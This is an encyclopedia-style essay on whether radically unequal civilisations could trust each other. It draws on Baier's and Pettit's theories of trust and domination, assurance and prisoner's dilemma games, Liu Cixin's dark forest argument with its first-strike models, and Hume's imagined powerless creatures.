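# Trust between radically different civilisations, and what could support it

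## What trust is and what a large gap in power does to it

Trust between radically different civilisations is a problem in philosophy and game theory. The problem is whether two intelligent societies that arose separately, one far more capable than the other, could trust each other without the stronger ruling the weaker. No meeting between such societies is on record, so writers on the subject draw on rival animal species, treaties between unequal human nations, infants and their parents, and a good deal of science fiction.

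Civilisations can differ radically in several ways that need not go together. Their bodies may differ, so that one side breathes what poisons the other or lives a thousand times as long. Their minds may differ in how they reason and communicate, or in whether they have anything like fear, shame or affection. They may value different things. They may need the same metals and sunlight, or have no use for anything the other needs. Finally, they may differ in capability, which produces the power gap, meaning the difference in what each side can do to the other, including what it can take or destroy. Very different bodies don't imply a power gap, and a million years of technology could separate two civilisations that are otherwise nearly identical.

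### Trust and reliance

Much of the modern philosophy of trust goes back to Annette Baier's 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*, which distinguishes trust from reliance. We rely on others when we count on their behaviour for any reason, including their fear or self-interest, but to trust them is to count on their goodwill. After someone has poisoned goods at the local shop, people may go on buying food there because they have no choice. They no longer trust the people around them, but they still rely on new security guards to frighten off poisoners and on the shopkeeper's interest in profit. When trust fails, we can be betrayed and not just disappointed. Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, might have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he would not have betrayed them.

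Baier defined trust, as a first approximation, as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or lack of goodwill. The trusting party accepts that another could harm it, because it expects that the other won't. The goodwill can be slight, as in Baier's examples of enemies who hold their fire at a white flag and a passenger who falls asleep among strangers on a train. Philosophers still disagree about whether goodwill is what separates trust from reliance (Mackenzie 2020, *Vulnerability, Insecurity and the Pathologies of Trust and Distrust*). The disagreement matters more for alien minds than for humans, since a mind with a different history might have nothing we could call goodwill.

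On Baier's analysis, A trusts B with some valued thing C, and B has some discretion over how to look after it. B can then fail by overreaching. A babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple, and paints it, is untrustworthy as a babysitter however kind his motives. Similarly, a much more capable civilisation that tried to end a weaker one's wars or religion could break trust even if it acted from real goodwill. B's discretion also lets it hide harm by passing off malice as an honest mistake, so A may keep trusting B while the losses continue. Baier thought this exposure to harm not yet noticed was the special danger of trust. The danger presumably grows with the gap in ability, since the weaker side may not understand what the stronger is doing well enough to check it.

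Baier complained that moral philosophers had looked mostly at trust between equals, and above all at contracts. A contract spells out what each side will do and the penalty for failing to do it, which suits wary strangers who can each enforce that penalty but works poorly for parties who lack that power or a common language. Baier's counterexample was the infant, who depends wholly on its parents and trusts them before it can understand a promise. Trust is therefore possible across an enormous gap in power, but the infant's trust depends on special conditions. Infants start out with some trust, and trust is much easier to maintain than to start. Parents who love a child treat its good as part of their own, so they would harm themselves by harming it. They are also vulnerable to the child, slightly at first and more as the child grows and they age. Two civilisations meeting for the first time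 could not count on any of these conditions.

Baier also proposed a test of whether trust is decent or corrupt, which is whether it would survive each side learning what the other relies on. If a husband relies on his wife's fear of his revenge, and she relies on his blindness to what she does behind his back, each will undo the arrangement on finding out. If both rely on the other's concern for their children, the knowledge does no damage and may even help. A relationship that depends on threats or cover-ups fails the test. Baier allowed exceptions, since some fear of punishment is a proper part of citizens' trust that others will not commit crimes. Between civilisations, a peace would fail the test if the weaker side kept it out of terror, or if it lasted only because the stronger side had overlooked something. Baier later warned, in *Trust* (1991), of exploitation that people do not notice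 for long periods because it is bland and friendly.

A truster might count on the other person's desire to be well thought of, as well as on their goodwill. The political philosopher Philip Pettit explained how in his 1995 essay *The Cunning of Trust*. Most people want others to think well of them. When you openly rely on someone, you show that you think well of them, and they risk losing your good opinion if they let you down. Trusting them therefore gives them part of their reason for acting well, so a truster who understands this can sensibly trust a person of doubtful character, relying on their desire for good opinion rather than their virtue. Pettit's *Trust, Reliance and the Internet* (2004) made the same idea part of the meaning of trust in its rich sense, which involves showing that you rely on someone in the expectation that this will strengthen their reason and motive to prove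 reliable.

Pettit's mechanism looks useful for unlike civilisations because it needs no common goals. But the stronger party must be able to recognise the gesture of trust and must care what the weaker side, or some onlooker, thinks of it. Pettit doubted that people who know each other only through the internet have rational grounds for trusting one another in this way, and civilisations that exchange only signals across space would have even weaker grounds. A far more powerful civilisation may also care about the good opinion of its peers but be indifferent to that of weaker civilisations.

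### Domination

Pettit is better known for a theory of freedom that casts doubt on the idea of trusting a far stronger party. The theory, called republican after its Roman sources, holds that people are free when nobody dominates them. One agent dominates another when it can interfere in the other's choices as it pleases, whether or not it ever does. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, illustrates this with a set of open doors. If a doorkeeper can shut any of them at will, you walk through only because the doorkeeper lets you, however kind the doorkeeper is.

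*Does a Mugger Dominate?* (Gädeke 2020) quotes Pettit's phrase that the dominated party depends "on my will remaining a goodwill". Baier describes trust in nearly the same way, as requiring vulnerability to another's goodwill, and vulnerability to the goodwill of a vastly stronger party looks like domination. If Baier and Pettit are both right, a weaker civilisation that trusts a stronger one seems to have accepted a master, and no amount of kind treatment would change that, though philosophers dispute how much is wrong with a benevolent master.

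One reply is that unused power does not dominate. Jeremy Waldron, whom Gädeke cites as a critic of Pettit, holds that the prospect of interference is what matters, and that we discuss capacities only to work out how probable interference is. On that view, a civilisation with excellent grounds for expecting restraint has little to complain of, and the puzzle largely disappears. Christopher McCammon's *Domination* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a related worry called "cheap domination". Some group could always gang up on any one of us. If the bare possibility counts, everyone is dominated all the time, and it makes no sense to call domination an injustice. The standard answer is that the people who could gang up on you have not organised themselves to do it. That answer is less reassuring between civilisations, because a far stronger civilisation may already have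 the organisation it needs.

Gädeke argues instead that power amounts to domination only when laws, norms or settled practices support it, as they supported the power of slaveholders and of husbands under traditional marriage law. A mugger who points a gun at you in a park has you at his mercy for a few minutes, but without such support he does not dominate you. First contact between strangers from different worlds would resemble the mugging, because they would have no common laws or norms. On this account the stronger side would not dominate the weaker, but the weaker side would be no safer. Trust is mostly wanted for lasting relationships, however, and these would soon acquire norms of their own, quite possibly norms that favour the strong.

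Pettit's conditions for domination allow a more promising way to avoid it. Power dominates only if it is arbitrary, which means roughly that nothing effective controls it. A judge can do a great deal to a defendant without dominating anyone if effective controls bind the judge. Pettit's remedy is therefore a set of legal institutions that give everyone an equal status. Between two civilisations with a vast gap in power, it is hard to see who would run those institutions. A promise from the stronger side runs into the commitment problem, which is that a promise is hard to believe if the side making it will gain by breaking it once power has shifted.

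A weaker civilisation is vulnerable whether it trusts or not, so it is unclear what accepting that vulnerability would mean. It can still decide whether to hide, arm and keep watch. Baier described trust as an alternative to vigilance and to the threat of sanctions, so a weak civilisation trusts when it lays aside some of these precautions. Mackenzie points out that human trust relieves some of the insecurity of depending on others but opens the truster to betrayal and exploitation, and the same applies here. Whether trust is worth the risk depends on what the other side is likely to do.

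### Two games

Game theorists study choices of this kind with small tables. Two sides, A and B, each choose to hold back or to attack, and neither sees the other's choice first. The first number in each cell is how good the outcome is for A, the second how good it is for B. The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
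| A attacks | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by attacking, whatever B does. If B holds back, attacking gets A 5 instead of 4, and if B attacks, it gets A 2 instead of 0. B is in the same position, so both attack and get 2, when both could have had 4 by holding back. Game theorists call attack "strictly dominant" here, which is unrelated to domination in Pettit's sense. Slantchev, in a review of Andrew Kydd's book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, writes that analysts of international politics usually assume that states face this game. If they are right, reassurance is useless, because even with proof that B is peaceful, A would still do better to attack and get 5.

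Now lower the reward for attacking a side that holds back from 5 to 3. The result is an assurance game, in which both sides do best by holding back but each prefers to attack if it expects an attack:

| Assurance game | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A attacks | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The game is also known as the stag hunt. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms 2001) traces it to a story of Rousseau's in which hunters can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them will run off after a passing hare. The game has two outcomes, peace and war, that are stable because neither side gains by changing its choice alone.

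A's best choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to hold back. Call that probability *p*. If A holds back, it gets 4 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, an average of 4*p*. If A attacks, it gets 3 with probability *p* and 2 otherwise, an average of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding back is better only when 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, which means *p* must be greater than two-thirds.

That is a high threshold for strangers to meet. If A doesn't know what B will do and treats the two possibilities as equally likely, holding back is worth 2 on average and attacking is worth 2.5. Attacking is therefore risk-dominant, meaning it is the better choice at even odds. Both sides prefer peace, and each may know that the other does, but they can still end up at war because neither is confident enough that the other will hold back.

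How confident a side must be in the other before it cooperates depends on the payoffs. If a side that held back under attack kept 1 instead of 0, it would need to be only a little more than half sure of the other. In the stag hunt in Skyrms (2007), each side gets 3 when both cooperate, 1 for cooperating alone, and 2 for defecting whatever the other does, so there too cooperating is the better choice for a side that is more than half sure of its partner. A proposed support for peace can therefore work by raising each side's confidence in the other or by changing the payoffs so that less confidence is enough.

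Both tables treat the two sides as equals, and Baier objected to philosophers' fascination with the prisoner's dilemma partly for this reason. A power gap changes the payoffs. If A in the assurance game is so strong that it still gets 3 when it holds back and B attacks, then holding back is worth 3 + *p* to A and attacking is worth 2 + *p*. A therefore does better by holding back whatever it expects of B, so fear no longer gives it a reason to attack.

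Suppose A also wants something B has, so that attacking a peaceful B is worth 5 to A. Attacking is now worth 2 + 3*p*, and it is the better choice once A is more than half sure that B will hold back. B's peaceful reputation, which protected it in the original assurance game, now makes an attack more likely. While the gap stays wide, the weaker side's safety depends on what the stronger side wants and hardly at all on what it fears. Hume concluded from a similar imbalance that the stronger side would owe the weaker no justice. If the stronger side expects the weaker to catch up, however, it has reason to fear it again.

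### Three proposed grounds for trust

The most commonly proposed grounds for trust between unlike civilisations are shared values, shared descent and the absence of competition over resources. Baier was writing about people, but some of her remarks are relevant to all three grounds.

Baier thought the best reason to be confident that someone will look after what you care about is that they care about it too. This is the argument for basing trust on shared values. Caring about the same thing rules out ill will, though Baier admitted that it leaves room for disagreement over how best to look after it. Anyone who bases trust on shared values therefore has to explain why a stronger civilisation that loved the same things would not decide that it could look after them better, and take over.

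Of the possible grounds for trust, shared descent is the closest to the bond between parent and child. Civilisations with a common ancestor might have inherited ways of thinking and feeling that let them understand each other. But a long separation could erode that inheritance, so anyone who defends this ground has to explain what would survive and why it would restrain the stronger side when the two met again.

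The case for non-competition starts from another of Baier's remarks, that trusting is rational where one has no reason to suspect strong conflicting motives. Two civilisations that needed nothing of each other's would seem to meet this condition, and in the last game above A would lose its reason to attack, because B would have nothing that could provide the extra payoff. But lacking a motive to harm is not the same as having goodwill, so different needs support reliance more easily than trust. Those needs also have to stay different, and a civilisation powerful enough to cross between stars may find uses for matter and energy that it did not need when the two sides first met. Anyone who proposes non-competition as a basis for trust therefore has to show why the stronger side's needs would not grow to include what the weaker side lives on.

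## Two civilisations that detect each other but cannot talk: the dark forest

The best-known argument against trust between civilisations comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), the second book of a Chinese science-fiction trilogy. In it, the astrophysicist Ye Wenjie gives a sociologist, Luo Ji, two axioms for "cosmic sociology". The first is that survival is the primary need of a civilisation, and the second is that civilisations keep growing while the total matter in the universe stays constant. She also mentions a chain of suspicion and a technological explosion, and leaves Luo Ji to work out the rest.

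Luo Ji concludes that the universe is like a dark forest full of armed hunters, each trying to move silently. A hunter who finds anyone else, even "a delicate infant", has to shoot. *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé, 2023) presents the idea as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we have seen no sign of other civilisations when there are so many planets. Other civilisations may exist but keep quiet because revealing their position invites destruction.

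### From two axioms to a first strike

The axioms supply a motive for conflict. If every civilisation grows and matter is finite, each will eventually take what others could have used. Because survival comes first, no gain from trade could make up for extinction, so the conflict is hard to settle by bargaining. But *Dark Forest Theory* (Ou, 2026) shows with some examples that two civilisations could satisfy both axioms and still live in peace. They might be able to check each other's intentions, or a third power might punish whoever broke a treaty. Attacks might nearly always fail. Or the two might interact so often that each could retaliate repeatedly against an attack, which gives patient parties a reason to keep the peace. Liu's conclusion needs further premises that rule these cases out.

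Liu uses the chain of suspicion to argue that neither civilisation can check whether the other is peaceful. Suppose A and B are both peaceful, but A doesn't know that B is. Even if A found out, it would not know whether B thought A was peaceful, and B might attack out of fear. B has the same doubts about A, and each can wonder what the other makes of its doubts. Human rivals can interrupt this regress by talking, but a civilisation that sends a question to a star 200 light years away must wait 400 years for an answer. The delay also rules out frequent dealings.

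The technological explosion explains why a strong civilisation would attack a weak one. Technology can advance enormously in a few centuries, which is less time than a message and a fleet may need to cross between stars. A civilisation that looks harmless now may be dangerous later, so the stronger side can't count on keeping its lead. Without this premise, the stronger side would be too far ahead to fear the weaker one, as in the unequal version of the assurance game, and would lose its reason to strike first.

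The argument also assumes that there is no interstellar authority and that attacks usually work. Effective attacks are at least plausible. *MAD with aliens?* (Korhonen, 2013) calculates that a tonne of spacecraft moving at half the speed of light carries as much energy as 3.33 gigatonnes of TNT, about half the yield of all the nuclear weapons on Earth. Any ship fast enough to travel between stars in a reasonable time could therefore also be used as a weapon.

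Ou turns these conditions into a game between two civilisations that have located each other. Let *q* be the chance that an attack destroys its target, and *r* the chance that the other side will attack. A civilisation that waits is destroyed if the other side attacks and succeeds, which has probability *rq*. A civilisation that attacks first is destroyed only if its attack fails and the return attack succeeds, which has probability (1 − *q*)*q*. Attacking is safer when *r* is greater than 1 − *q*, ignoring the resources used on the weapon, which are trivial next to extinction. If nine in ten attacks succeed, a civilisation should attack once it puts the chance of being attacked above one in ten. If only three in ten succeed, that chance has to exceed seven in ten.

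Whether the chain of suspicion drives *r* up to certainty depends on how much danger civilisations tolerate before they attack. Suppose one civilisation in ten attacks whatever happens, so that everyone faces a danger of at least 0.1. If peaceful civilisations attack with a probability equal to the danger they see, the danger rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.19, then to 0.27, and eventually to 1. Ou points out that this calculation assumes a peculiar spread of tolerances. If all the peaceful ones instead follow the rule above, and eight attacks in ten succeed, they attack only when the danger exceeds 0.2, so it stays at 0.1. If 95 attacks in a hundred succeed, a danger of 0.1 is enough to make them all attack at once.

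Even when the chain of suspicion stops, peace is precarious. If eight attacks in ten succeed, peace and war are both stable, but war is risk-dominant, meaning that attacking is the safer choice for a civilisation unsure what the other will do. In this example, war remains risk-dominant as long as attacks succeed more than 45% of the time.

Liu's case for hiding is a good deal stronger than his case for attacking because it requires much weaker assumptions. A civilisation should keep quiet if some others are hostile, broadcasting makes detection more likely, and extinction is bad enough to outweigh whatever it might gain from contact.

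In Naudé's version of the argument, which follows an earlier analysis by Shehab Yasser, a civilisation gains something by destroying its neighbour, however peaceful the neighbour is, so it does best to attack as soon as it learns the neighbour exists. Naudé compares this game to the prisoner's dilemma. The gain is supposed to be the value of averting a future attack, but that value depends on how likely the attack is, and a fixed reward assumes that likelihood in advance. If destroying a harmless neighbour is worth nothing in itself, the two sides are in an assurance game, and reassurance could still prevent an attack.

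### Why a message might not help

In *A Game of Stars*, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) argue that civilisations in different star systems would find it almost impossible to reassure each other. They begin with a game between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Dam (2026) reviews such models in *First Attack, Final Offensive* and reports that war is the risk-dominant outcome of this game, and that Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis use an informal argument to extend the result to humanity and an alien civilisation.

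As in the assurance game, a player attacks if it has no idea what the other will do, because it would lose more by wrongly holding back than by wrongly attacking. This creates a Hobbesian trap, in which both sides prefer peace but attack because each fears the other will strike first.

Washington and Moscow could talk to each other, but Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis doubt that civilisations in different star systems could, however many signals they exchanged. They adopt a theory of meaning on which words get their meaning from their use in a context. A linguist can learn an unknown language, a task philosophers call radical translation, by living among its speakers, watching what they do as they speak and trying out replies. Civilisations that exchange radio messages have no shared surroundings to point at, and an answer may take longer than a human lifetime to arrive, so neither could learn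 from signals alone what the other meant.

They conclude that contact is an underrated threat to human survival. Even knowing where an alien civilisation is would be dangerous, because anyone who knew could easily contact it. They stop short of recommending an attack, and Dam quotes them as saying it "might be premature" to conclude that we ought to strike first.

Translation may matter less than Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis suppose. In the same assurance game, a side that intends to attack gets 3 if the other side holds back but only 2 if both attack. It therefore wants the other side to think it is peaceful, and would promise peace just as a peaceful side would. Ou makes the same point about declarations in general: if hostile and friendly civilisations can send the same words without giving anything up, the words are no evidence of the sender's intentions. Even perfect translation would leave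 the two sides in the trap, unless a message could show something about its sender that a hostile civilisation couldn't fake.

The philosopher Steven Firth thinks the two sides would know more about each other than this suggests, even without talking. *First contact could turn out well for humanity* (Koberlein, 2023) summarises his argument. We would know that the aliens had evolved under the same physics as us and had developed technology, which takes cooperation. If they had travelled to us, they had probably also survived serious social and environmental crises. Firth adds that only players who put safety first fall into the trap. Players who focused on the rewards of cooperation would approach each other cautiously but hopefully, and each could expect the other to see this.

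In the assurance game, Firth's evidence is a reason to start with a higher estimate of the probability that the other side will hold back. With the earlier payoffs, that estimate has to exceed two-thirds, and it isn't clear that the evidence raises it that far. Technology shows that the members of a society cooperate with one another, but the Europeans who conquered the Americas also cooperated with one another. Liu's survival axiom is exactly the assumption that civilisations won't look to rewards. Firth's argument works best against readers who accept the trap without noticing how much it depends on that axiom.

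### Reasoning about the other side's reasoning

A civilisation might also estimate what its neighbour will do by reasoning from the neighbour's point of view. *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) uses a computer simulation to test whether this would help.

Two civilisations occupy fixed positions on a square. Each has a technology level that rises along an S-shaped curve and determines how far it can see and attack. At each step the program picks one at random, and that civilisation can attack, hide or do nothing. An attack within range always destroys a weaker target and never a stronger one. Hiding makes a civilisation look less advanced than it is. A destroyed civilisation loses 1 point, and an attacker may lose a smaller amount, which mostly represents moral reluctance. Kuusela and Roy call a civilisation selfish if it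 loses nothing by attacking, and weakly universalist if it loses 0.1, so that destroying another is a tenth as bad for it as being destroyed.

The civilisations also differ in how they reason. Those at level 1 assume the other side acts at random. Those at level 2 assume the other side is at level 1, so they work out what it would rationally do given its beliefs.

The most relevant experiments put a strong civilisation next to a weak one that might overtake it. A selfish strong civilisation always attacked. A weakly universalist one at level 1 assumed its neighbour acted at random, which would be dangerous once the neighbour had better weapons, so it attacked more often the surer it was of being overtaken. At level 2 it never attacked, because it could work out that a weakly universalist neighbour that had overtaken it would have no reason to fear it, and that even a small moral concern would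 then keep the neighbour from destroying it.

Kuusela and Roy then made each side unsure of the other's values, with a 50% chance that the other was selfish. The strong side, still at level 2 and weakly universalist, now attacked up to about 23% of the time, mainly when it was fairly sure of being overtaken. The margin of error is just under 25 percentage points either way, so the exact rate is unreliable, but in the earlier experiment the strong side had never attacked. The weak side, which had almost never hidden when it knew the strong side's values, now hid between 30% and 50% of the time.

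The paper's title is therefore a little misleading. Reasoning about each other's reasoning got both civilisations out of the trap except when they didn't know each other's values. A small scruple on each side was enough for peace if each side knew about the other's. But a neighbour's scruples alone could not make the weak side safe, because the neighbour might still attack if it doubted whether the weak side had scruples too.

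The simulation favours attackers in several ways. Each side knows where the other is, attacks arrive instantly, and a stronger attacker never fails. There are only two civilisations, so nobody else can object.

### Survivors and witnesses

Korhonen argues that no real attacker would have these advantages, and takes the Cold War as a guide. American planners once took an argument much like Liu's seriously. In 1954 an advance study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to provoke war with the Soviet Union before it had enough thermonuclear weapons to be a real menace. Nobody carried it out. Some officials objected on moral grounds, and some Soviet bombs would almost certainly have got through.

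An interstellar attacker escapes punishment only if four conditions hold. It must identify everything essential to the victim and its allies, hit those targets hard enough, and permanently destroy the victim's and allies' ability to retaliate, and there must be no other civilisation willing and able to attack it in response. The chance of escaping is the product of the four probabilities. If the attacker is 95% sure of each, its chance of escaping is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, which leaves a 19% chance of punishment. If it is 90% sure of each, the chance of punishment rises to about 34%.

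Even 90% may be optimistic, because the attacker's information would be old. If a million civilisations were spread evenly through the galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart. An attack at nearly the speed of light would then arrive about 400 years after the light that prompted it left the target. The attacker might also misread what it saw. Korhonen imagines a sixteenth-century invader who approaches a modern beach resort, sees the sails of the pleasure boats and decides that the locals are no match for a war galleon. A weak-looking civilisation might even be a decoy built by a stronger one to lure out aggressors.

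Survivors are another problem for an attacker. Korhonen estimates that five thousand people, growing in number by 1% a year, could restore a population of seven billion in a little over 700 years. The correct figure is about 1,400 years, but either is short for a civilisation that went to war to secure its long-term future.

Korhonen makes a separate argument for very wide power gaps. An attacker has no security reason to strike a victim that could never threaten it, and a victim that could threaten it may also be able to retaliate. This leaves out a victim that is harmless now but will be dangerous later, the case Liu's technological explosion describes. Korhonen concedes that humanity may be in this position, like the Soviet Union before its first bomb. The argument also covers only attacks made out of fear, so it would not apply to a civilisation that thought it had a sacred duty to exterminate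 its inferiors.

An attacker that does act out of fear has to weigh the 0.185 chance of punishment against the risk of waiting. That chance should deter a civilisation that thinks its neighbour is probably harmless, but it would hardly deter one that is nearly sure its neighbour is about to attack.

The absence of witnesses is the hardest of Korhonen's four conditions to check, because an attacker can study its victim but not a civilisation it has never detected. A witness doesn't have to care about the victim to respond, because it has learned that the attacker destroys strangers, and the witness is also a stranger to the attacker. Chao Yu, writing about Liu's argument in 2015, used the novel's metaphor to argue that if a hunter shoots a child in the forest, more formidable hunters may come looking for the shooter.

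Jebari and Asker (2024) argue in *Saved by the Dark Forest* that unseen civilisations are a reason for calm. Finding one civilisation nearby would suggest that there are many more, since a neighbour would be an odd coincidence if civilisations were rare. None of them has attacked us, which suggests that something holds them back, even if we don't know what it is. If both sides of a new contact reason this way and assume the other is unlikely to attack, they avoid the trap.

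But the Earth might have escaped attack only because nobody has noticed it, in which case its safety would end on contact. There is also a selection effect, because any civilisation that asks why it has not been destroyed must have survived so far, whether or not anything restrains the others.

Unseen civilisations could also be the attackers. Navarro and Pereau (2026), in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, apply the volunteer's dilemma to a civilisation whose position has become known. Each of the others wants it destroyed but would rather leave the attack to someone else. As the number of onlookers grows, each has more reason to hold back, but the chance that at least one attacks approaches 1 − *c*/*v*, where *c* is what an onlooker loses by attacking and *v* is what each gains from the target's destruction. If the loss is a tenth of the gain, the chance approaches 90%.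 Unseen civilisations protect weak ones only if they worry more about attackers than about newcomers.

### How much depends on parties nobody has seen

The decision to attack thus depends partly on guesses about undetected civilisations. Harvey Dam of the University of Utah has proved a theorem about how much such guesses matter. Dam examined sixteen analyses of first strikes. Ten of them, including Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis's game and Kuusela and Roy's simulation, assume a fixed and known set of players.

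Dam's theorem concerns a civilisation, V, that has located another, U, and wants only to survive as long as possible. V can strike U, collaborate with it or do neither. Time is divided into a first step and *n* later ones, and V judges each option by the expected number of steps that begin while it still exists. V can never be certain that it has found everyone nearby. An unseen party might attack V, help V or strike U, and its choice may depend on what V does.

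Suppose first that no unseen party acts. V can then compare its courses using only what it knows about U. Let *m* be the better course's lead over an alternative, measured in expected steps.

Suppose the worst case for the better course, in which unseen parties attack V if it takes that course and help V if it takes the alternative. Let *a* be the chance that V gets through a step in which nobody attacks or helps it. The model allows no attack on V in the first step, and an attack in the second takes effect only at the third, so unseen parties can change V's prospects only for the last *n* − 1 steps. V's chance of reaching any one of those steps is at most *a*. The alternative can therefore come out ahead by almost *a*(*n* − 1) steps, but never by more than that.

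If V gives probability *w* to an unseen party acting, the better course is certain to remain the better bet only when its expected gain, (1 − *w*)*m*, is at least as large as the worst expected loss, *wa*(*n* − 1). Rearranging gives the threshold:

*w* ≤ *m* / (*m* + *a*(*n* − 1))

The lead *m* is always smaller than *a*(*n* − 1), because the better course can't beat the alternative by more than those last steps allow. The threshold is therefore below one half, whatever V knows about U.

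In Dam's main example, V knows that U will attack it in every later step, which is close to the strongest case for striking first. V survives an ordinary step with probability 0.9, an attack by U destroys V with probability 0.99, and a strike by V destroys U with probability 0.9. Over two later steps, V can expect 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it neither strikes nor collaborates. The lead from striking is 0.722 and *a*(*n* − 1) is 0.9, so the threshold is 0.722 / (0.722 + 0.9), or 0.445. The table gives the thresholds for longer periods, and for a friendlier U that returns any collaboration and makes V certain to survive each later step in which nobody attacks.

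| V's better course if no unseen party acts | Later steps | Threshold, nothing assumed about unseen parties | Threshold if no unseen party would help V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike a known aggressor | 2 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| Strike a known aggressor | 6 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| Strike a known aggressor | 200 | 0.039 | 0.474 |
| Collaborate with a willing partner | 60 | 0.459 | 0.85 |

The fall to 0.039 depends on a generous assumption about how much a helper could do. Striking the aggressor only returns V to its ordinary risk of dying, which is one in ten at each step. An unseen helper could in principle keep V alive for nearly all of the two hundred steps, so over a long period the possible help outweighs anything V can gain by striking. If V could assume that nobody would help, the threshold would stay near 0.47.

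Collaboration gains much more from that assumption. Over sixty later steps, the willing partner gives V about 55 expected steps, compared with about 10 if V does neither. If no helper can improve on those 10, V has far more to gain by collaborating than it could miss out on, and the threshold rises to 0.85. The threshold can approach one if V knows the located party completely and assumes that no unseen party would help it. V would seldom know a newly detected civilisation that well.

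Distance also matters, because a distant party takes time to respond. In the six-step example, the threshold for striking rises from 0.398 to 0.768 if V assumes that no unseen party could respond before the fifth later step, though V can't know that this is true.

Below the threshold of 0.445, striking remains the better bet whatever else V believes about the unseen parties. Above it, the best choice depends on what V thinks they would do, and V may still do best to strike if it has good reason to think they would not punish it. Dam recommends no course. The theorem limits advice to strike, collaborate or stay away that rests on facts about the detected party alone. Such advice can still hold for a V that knows every other course would destroy it, since no unseen party could then make those courses better.

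Witnesses don't always make restraint the safer choice either. Dam describes a case in which a much stronger hostile civilisation plans to attack V with its only weapon. V's strike on U reveals V to a weak hostile civilisation, which attacks V first. Since V may now be dead before the stronger civilisation's weapon arrives, that civilisation uses it elsewhere. V usually survives the weak attack, and with Dam's numbers it can expect to survive for 4.87 of seven steps after striking, compared with 1.97 if it does nothing. The case is contrived, but it shows that strikes aren't always more dangerous when others may be watching.

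### Peace through fear of exposure

In Liu's trilogy, a weak civilisation deters a stronger one by threatening to expose them both to the unseen hunters. A fleet from Trisolaris, a far more advanced world about four light years away, is on its way to take the Earth. Luo Ji threatens to broadcast the position of Trisolaris, which would also reveal the Earth's, and the Trisolarans divert the fleet. Navarro and Pereau model the standoff as a deterrence game in which revealing both positions leads to the annihilation of both planets. To deter Trisolaris, humanity needs a transmitter and somebody willing to use it, but not weapons that could defeat the Trisolarans.

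This is peace across a large power gap, but it rests on reliance rather than trust. Humans count on the Trisolarans' fear, and both sides know it. In the last book, *Death's End* (2010), Luo Ji hands control of the transmitter to a successor whom the Trisolarans judge unlikely to use it, and they attack within minutes. An arrangement passes Baier's test if it would survive each side learning what the other relies on. The Trisolarans knew what humans relied on and used that knowledge to time their attack.

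A real civilisation that held back for fear of survivors and witnesses would be no more trustworthy, though a weaker neighbour could reasonably rely on its restraint while the fear lasted. That fear might keep the neighbour alive but still leave it open to domination. Distant witnesses could notice the destruction of a planet and fear that they would be next. They would have less reason to act, and perhaps nothing to see, if the stronger civilisation took over the weaker one's government.

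## Whether the strong owe the powerless anything: Hume's imagined creatures

Fear of survivors and witnesses can restrain a strong civilisation only if it has somebody to fear. In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined a species of rational creatures living among humans, but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thought that the laws of humanity would require us to treat these creatures gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could have no rights or property against us.

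The creatures would have to immediately give up whatever we wanted. They would keep their possessions only with our permission, and nothing but our compassion and kindness would restrain us. Hume refused to call this a society, because society "supposes a degree of equality".

A civilisation in the creatures' position could appeal to the stronger side's kindness but could claim nothing by right. What it would lose depends on what justice covers. The economist Robert Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerablity Objection*, lists three rules that Hume's earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* counts as justice: people must leave each other's possessions alone, transfer property only by consent, and keep their promises. Humanity covers other duties, such as relieving misery. A strong civilisation could therefore take the weaker one's planet, resettle the inhabitants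 somewhere comfortable and arguably meet the demands of humanity, though it would still dominate them. Breaking a treaty with them would be no injustice either, because Hume thought people should keep their promises in order to "secure mutual trust and confidence", and the strong do not need the creatures' trust.

### Justice as a convention among rough equals

Hume's verdict on the creatures follows from his view that justice exists only because it is useful. To show this, he imagined people in different conditions and asked whether anyone would still want rules of property. If nature supplied everything in abundance, nobody would divide it up, just as nobody claims to own the air. If people cared about others as much as about themselves, they would need no promises or boundary markers. At the other extreme, survivors of a shipwreck may grab whatever might save them, and a good man who falls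 among ruffians may arm himself with anyone's sword. Justice is useful only between these extremes, where goods are scarce but work can increase them, and where people favour themselves and their friends but can learn that restraint benefits them. Philosophers call these conditions the circumstances of justice.

The passage about the creatures adds rough equality to the list. Baier's *Hume on Resentment* (1980) points out that the *Treatise* had not mentioned this condition, and that equality here means the ability to make others feel one's resentment.

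The condition makes sense given how Hume thought rules of justice arise. In Sugden's reconstruction, they begin as tacit agreements between self-interested people. Two farmers can both gain by taking turns to help with each other's harvest, and two neighbours by leaving each other's goods alone. Each keeps to the rule because the other does. People later come to see the rule as a moral duty, because bystanders sympathise with the victims when somebody breaks it.

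The creatures have nothing to offer in such a bargain. If we promised not to take their goods, they could only promise not to take ours, and they could never have taken ours anyway. They could promise to work for us, but we could already command their labour.

Hume thought that humans stand in this relation to animals. He added that Europeans in the Americas had been tempted to imagine the same about the native peoples, and had thrown off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". This example weakens any hope of relying on gentle treatment, because the Europeans' belief that they stood so far above the native peoples seems to have removed their kindness along with their sense of justice. Hume took European superiority for granted, but his word "imagine" suggests that he thought it smaller than the superiority of humans over animals.

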